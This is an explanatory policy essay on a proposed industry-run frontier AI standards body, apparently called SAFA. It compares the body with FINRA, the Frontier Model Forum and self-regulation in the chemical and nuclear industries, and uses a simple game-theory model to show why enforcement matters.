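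The version that attracted most attention was *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It proposed a standards body under federal oversight, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year.

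In *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who praised the idea. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something tougher, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, much as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

The administration was working on a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Officials hoped to satisfy banks worried about AI-assisted hacking as well as AI companies, which had complained about the government's improvised restrictions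 in June.

The SEC is an odd choice to oversee biology tests. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) explains the choice by saying that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. This is overstated, since Thomas notes that Congress has also set up supervised bodies for the power grid, futures trading and horse racing. But each of those arrangements covers one industry, so any agency would probably need a new law to do the same for AI.

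In August the plan met opposition. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*, drawing on Politico's reporting, describes a call in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta raised concerns about the proposed regulator with President Trump. Zuckerberg had argued publicly that delaying a model by even a month would risk America's lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suggested instead a weaker, voluntary scheme like the one Hollywood uses to rate films.

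A draft executive order then stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, points to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true. 李 adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

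OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or in early 2027.

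The companies had not announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members by early December. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about the top job. 李 reports that others under discussion for leading roles included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but cautions that the working group had not contacted everyone on its list.

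The pool of experts is small, so possible scientific advisers can have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes, for example, runs METR, which might want SAFA's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, the government's testing office. Both know the subject extremely well, but they would need clear rules about which decisions to stay out of.

### How SAFA would differ from the Forum

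All three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which gives advice. SAFA would set standards on many of the same subjects. The last column of this table combines details from Stan and 李.

| Function | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Describes methods its members use | Would set standards and support tests by third parties |
| Incidents | Runs a private exchange of warnings and advises on reporting systems | Would write rules for what developers report |
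| Outside assessors | Explains what makes a good assessor | Would set qualifications for auditors and certify them |
| Companies' own promises | Surveys and compares them | Would specify what a company must do to keep them |
| Which models count | Uses a definition to decide who may join | Would set benchmarks to decide which models need assessment |
| Research | Awards grants through the AI Safety Fund | No reported role |
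| Enforcement | None | Undecided |

The fourth row could make the most difference. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, has promised "robust" testing by outsiders. SAFA could define "robust" testing as at least 200 hours of work by a certified team with access to a version of Heron that doesn't refuse requests. An auditor could then check whether the developer had met that definition. The Forum has avoided setting required levels like this.

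The Forum could therefore develop methods, and SAFA could decide which to require. Google suggested something similar in June, when it listed the Forum's guidelines among the sources its proposed regulator could use. But the overlap might also produce two committees with many of the same people and little additional action. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation, 李 reports.

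SAFA could also help with the White House Accord, under which six companies promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The Accord leaves the choice of auditor to each company, and a common qualification for auditors would make it harder to choose a weak one. But SAFA may not exist by that deadline, and three of the six companies, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are not among its founders. Basu (2026) summed up the administration's message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board could in principle supervise SAFA, but there is no public sign that anyone intends this.

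### What the founders still have to decide

The largest gap is enforcement. Neither Stan nor 李 reports what SAFA would do if a member failed a test and released its model anyway.

The working group is also debating whether SAFA should test models itself or leave this to others. 李 writes that CAISI already tests models for dangerous abilities, but some of the group doubt that it has enough resources and want to add further tests. If SAFA and CAISI both tested Heron, they might disagree about whether it could break into a well-protected network. Without a rule for which result counts, the developer could rely on the more favourable one. The simplest arrangement would be for CAISI to run the tests that need classified information and SAFA to run the rest, with the stricter result counting where they overlap.

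The founders also haven't settled who can join or which companies the standards will cover. They don't expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, although a developer could be included later if one of its models reached the threshold. Leaving out Meta would be strange for a body meant to set rules for the frontier. Meta, one of the Forum's six members, could then follow the Forum's advice as it pleased while three of its rivals worked to a stricter standard.

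### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private organisation funded by the more than 3,000 brokerage firms it oversees. A firm that wants to trade securities for the public generally must join, and members must follow FINRA's rules as they would the law. To change a rule, FINRA submits a proposal to the SEC, which normally asks for public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

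FINRA's examiners visit firms and demand records, and refusing to cooperate is a violation. Most cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charge, a panel hears the case and can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Even this power depends on the government. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business without a public agency reviewing the decision first.

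Thomas reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so the firms it regulates cannot outvote the public governors. The Forum's board has no such majority of outsiders, and nobody has said how the founders would divide SAFA's board seats.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA without government backing |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | A company can decline to join, or leave |
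| Rules | The SEC approves them, and they bind like law | Members agree to them by contract |
| Examinations | Can demand records | Can see what members have agreed to show |
| Fines | Can impose them under federal law | Could collect them only from companies that had agreed to pay |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's main business | Damages a company's reputation, but it can still release models |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Whatever process the members set up |

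A contract could give SAFA some of these powers. Members might agree to open their records or pay a deposit that they would lose after a violation. But a company facing an expensive penalty could resign unless it had also agreed to a long notice period. Joint penalties would also need to be designed carefully to comply with competition law, particularly if they stopped a company from releasing a product.

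The comparison with FINRA has two other problems. First, FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, according to Politico as cited by The Next Web, but checking new products before release is the main reason to have a FINRA for AI. A drug regulator would be a closer match in that respect. Second, FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms without much effect on itself, but SAFA might lose a third of its income and much of its claim to represent the frontier if it expelled one of its three founders. Each founder would therefore be in a strong position to resist punishment.

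### Why two careful companies might both cut corners

A simple example from game theory shows why penalties matter. Heron's developer and one rival each choose either to protect, by spending three extra months on safeguards, or to skip this work and release sooner. The invented scores below show how well each company does from its own point of view, leaving out harm to others.

- If both protect, each gets 3. Neither loses ground, and the public trusts their products.
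- If one protects alone, it gets 0, because it pays for the delay and loses customers. The other gets 4.
- If neither protects, each gets 1. They release at the same time but both face more accidents and less trust.

Heron's developer doesn't know what its rival will do, so it considers both possibilities.

| What the rival does | Score if the developer protects | Score if it skips | Score if it skips and pays a penalty of 2 |
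|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Skips | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a penalty, skipping is better by 1 point in both rows. The rival faces the same choice, so both companies skip and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3. This can happen even if neither company is reckless and each wishes the other would agree to protect.

A penalty of 2 for skipping makes protecting the better choice in both rows, by 3 to 2 or by 0 to −1. Both companies now protect and get 3, so the penalty leaves them better off even though neither incurs it. This is the best reason to believe that AI companies might sincerely want a body that can punish them.

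The penalty must be large enough and likely enough. Since skipping gains a company 1 point, it stays away from skipping only if:

penalty × chance that the body catches it > 1

A penalty of 2 points deters violations if the body catches more than half of them. If it catches only a quarter, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. If each point is worth $100 million, the maximum fine for one violation under California's law, $1 million, would not change the decision even if the state caught every violation.

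Voluntary membership brings the problem back. Suppose the penalty applies only to members. If the rival stays in the body and protects, Heron's developer gets 3 by doing the same, but 4 by leaving and skipping. If the rival has left and is skipping, the developer gets 0 by staying and protecting, but 1 by leaving and skipping. Leaving is better in both cases, so both companies leave. They need a way to make membership hard to give up, which the law provides for FINRA.

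Real companies have somewhat more room to cooperate because they release models repeatedly. Each can protect for as long as the other does and respond if the other stops. This can work without fines, but only if each company can see what the other is doing. SAFA could help even with weak enforcement by having certified auditors publish whether each company met the standard. Customers might also prefer a certified model. A company that was far ahead, or expected the next model to decide who won the race, would have less reason to care about future releases.

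### What happened in the chemical industry

A gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Later that decade, the main trade association of American chemical manufacturers introduced Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow environmental and safety codes. In its first decade, the programme had no real penalties for ignoring the codes and did not require outside audits.

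King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that companies must report to the government, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of business. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work it requires.

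Members had chosen to join, so they may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used statistical methods to allow for this and still found that members' plants produced about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants.

The same researchers found a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and can injure its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may therefore have used the programme to solve problems that were expensive for them and neglected the rest.

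If AI companies behaved the same way, SAFA would work best against dangers that directly hurt the companies themselves, such as the theft of model weights. It would do less to prevent a small increase in the risk that a stranger builds a biological weapon, because most of that harm would fall on the public and might be hard to trace to one company. But such dangers to the public are a large part of why people want a standards body.

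### What happened in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could lead the public to reject every plant. INPO sends teams of experts to inspect each plant roughly every two years and gives it a grade. It doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives hear about their rivals' results at private meetings, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

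The industry's record improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough sign of how well a plant is run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or two around 1990. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison.

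Rees (1994) thought INPO had been effective, but his detailed study of it, *Hostages of Each Other*, also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without enough improvement. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's leaders soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator behind it.

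As with nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI company could bring harsh restrictions on all of them. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so an operator in Pennsylvania could share a better safety procedure with one in California without losing customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and SAFA would have neither the insurance arrangement nor a regulator like the NRC.

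INPO's methods could still be useful to SAFA. Experts from other companies could regularly inspect each company and report the results to its board without any new law. Insurers could charge more for a company that failed an inspection, and large customers could refuse to buy from it. These would be real penalties, though probably smaller than the gain from releasing a model before competitors do.

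### The case for starting now

Supporters argue that the government is too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this point by comparing the pace of frontier AI with ordinary federal rulemaking. A standard that takes three years to write would cover models that nobody uses any more. Hassabis wants to update tests about every quarter, at least at first, and replace those that have become too easy.

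A private body can also pay enough to hire experts. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress is very unlikely to let an agency pay. Google adds that staff with security clearances could study classified threats. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory create a public agency with the same freedoms, but it has not done so for other industries and has repeatedly set up supervised private bodies instead.

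This is a strong case for the body that Thomas, Google and Hassabis described, with a public agency approving its rules. It is a weaker case for SAFA as reported in September, which would have the speed and the salaries but no supervisor. Thomas thinks the body needs a supervisor partly to put pressure on the industry. Without that pressure, the body's easiest course would be to write one set of rules and stop. Under his plan, the agency could set a deadline for a rule on a particular subject and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate.

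SAFA's founders can reply that they asked for federal oversight first, and the order stalled. A private body could at least produce standards that a regulator could later adopt. Thomas himself suggests starting before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers, with protection from antitrust claims. The group would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI, and the government would then buy AI only from companies that complied. Losing federal contracts would be a real penalty, and imposing it would not require a new regulator. Legislators could also offer certified companies some protection from lawsuits, though that would give those companies less reason to be careful.

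### The case for a public regulator

The critics' main fear is that SAFA would take the place of a law. Their best evidence is that supporters of self-regulation see this as an advantage. Sacks, for example, argued for self-regulation on his podcast in August by saying that Hollywood's film ratings had held off more intrusive government action. The Next Web also points to an earlier plan for the government to review models, which began as a mandatory 90-day review and ended as a voluntary 30-day one.

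A private body would also choose which dangers deserve attention. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises Google for proposing a special regulator for national-security risks while leaving most other harms to existing law. A company that helps decide which risks get a special regulator can influence what lawmakers worry about. Google reasonably answers that a body full of weapons experts would be a poor regulator of chatbots for children. But the public should still have a say in which risks the special regulator covers.

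Secrecy is another concern. Under Google's plan, companies could respond to an auditor's findings and propose corrections before the auditor sent a final report to the regulator in confidence. Giving a company time to fix a security flaw makes sense. But if SAFA adopted this procedure, the only outsiders to read a damning report might work for a body that the company helped to found. SAFA could publish a summary of each audit, including any standard the company failed to meet, without revealing how to exploit any security flaws.

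Thomas makes a good case that a government agency might not be independent. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of agencies at will, so a public regulator might become stricter or more lenient after every election. A private board whose members serve long, overlapping terms could be more stable. Thomas wants the board to have two or three more independent members than industry members, and each new independent member to need majority support from both groups.

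But his board would work alongside an agency that could overrule it, while nobody could overrule SAFA's. Critics are therefore right about the current plan, even if a well-supervised private body could be as good as an agency. The founders could answer much of the criticism by giving outsiders most of the seats, publishing the standards and the results, and promising in SAFA's founding documents to accept public supervision when a law provides for it. A company that wanted SAFA only to prevent regulation would probably object to that promise.

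### Whether SAFA would keep out smaller and open-weight developers

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times reports that his objection is about who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect.

Testing costs about the same for small companies as for large ones, which is one reason for concern. Suppose certification costs $20 million per model. That is 1% of the budget for a $2 billion model, but 20% for a $100 million model. Three large companies could choose a thorough test in good faith and still make it much harder for a small rival to compete.

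Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Thomas also argues that the cost of taking part would be small compared with the computing bill for a frontier model. Both points reduce the problem, as long as someone trustworthy decides where the frontier begins. Under the reported plan, SAFA would decide, but Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency because established companies could otherwise draw the boundary to suit themselves.

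The exemption also creates a safety problem. Hassabis wants the benchmarks that define a frontier model to change as the technology improves. If the threshold rises, a model that needed testing in 2027 might be exempt by 2029, even though it could help someone make a weapon just as easily. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fix this, but it would cover more small developers every year as those abilities became cheaper to build. SAFA could base its fees on revenue and provide standard tests for free, so that it could cover dangerous models without bankrupting their developers.

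Open-weight developers have a complaint that is harder to answer. A standard that required companies to monitor users and close suspicious accounts would rule out any model that people can download, however harmless. The founders, who mainly sell access to closed models, would benefit from this. SAFA could avoid the problem by requiring a result instead of a method, so that a downloadable model could pass if it lacked the dangerous ability.

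Some open models would fail that test, but that would not make it unfair, because developers cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. Thomas proposes a public register of approved open models, with the government paying for the first test, which would spare small developers much of the cost.

Voting rights may be harder to settle than funding. Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board. Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the rules without giving them votes or board seats, partly because their staff could not get clearance for sensitive tests. If Cohere built a frontier model, it would be in the position that Gomez complains about. The need for clearance is a good reason to keep foreign companies out of classified work, but most rules about audits and incident reports involve no secrets. SAFA could publish drafts of these rules, let any developer comment,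 and explain why it accepted or rejected each objection.
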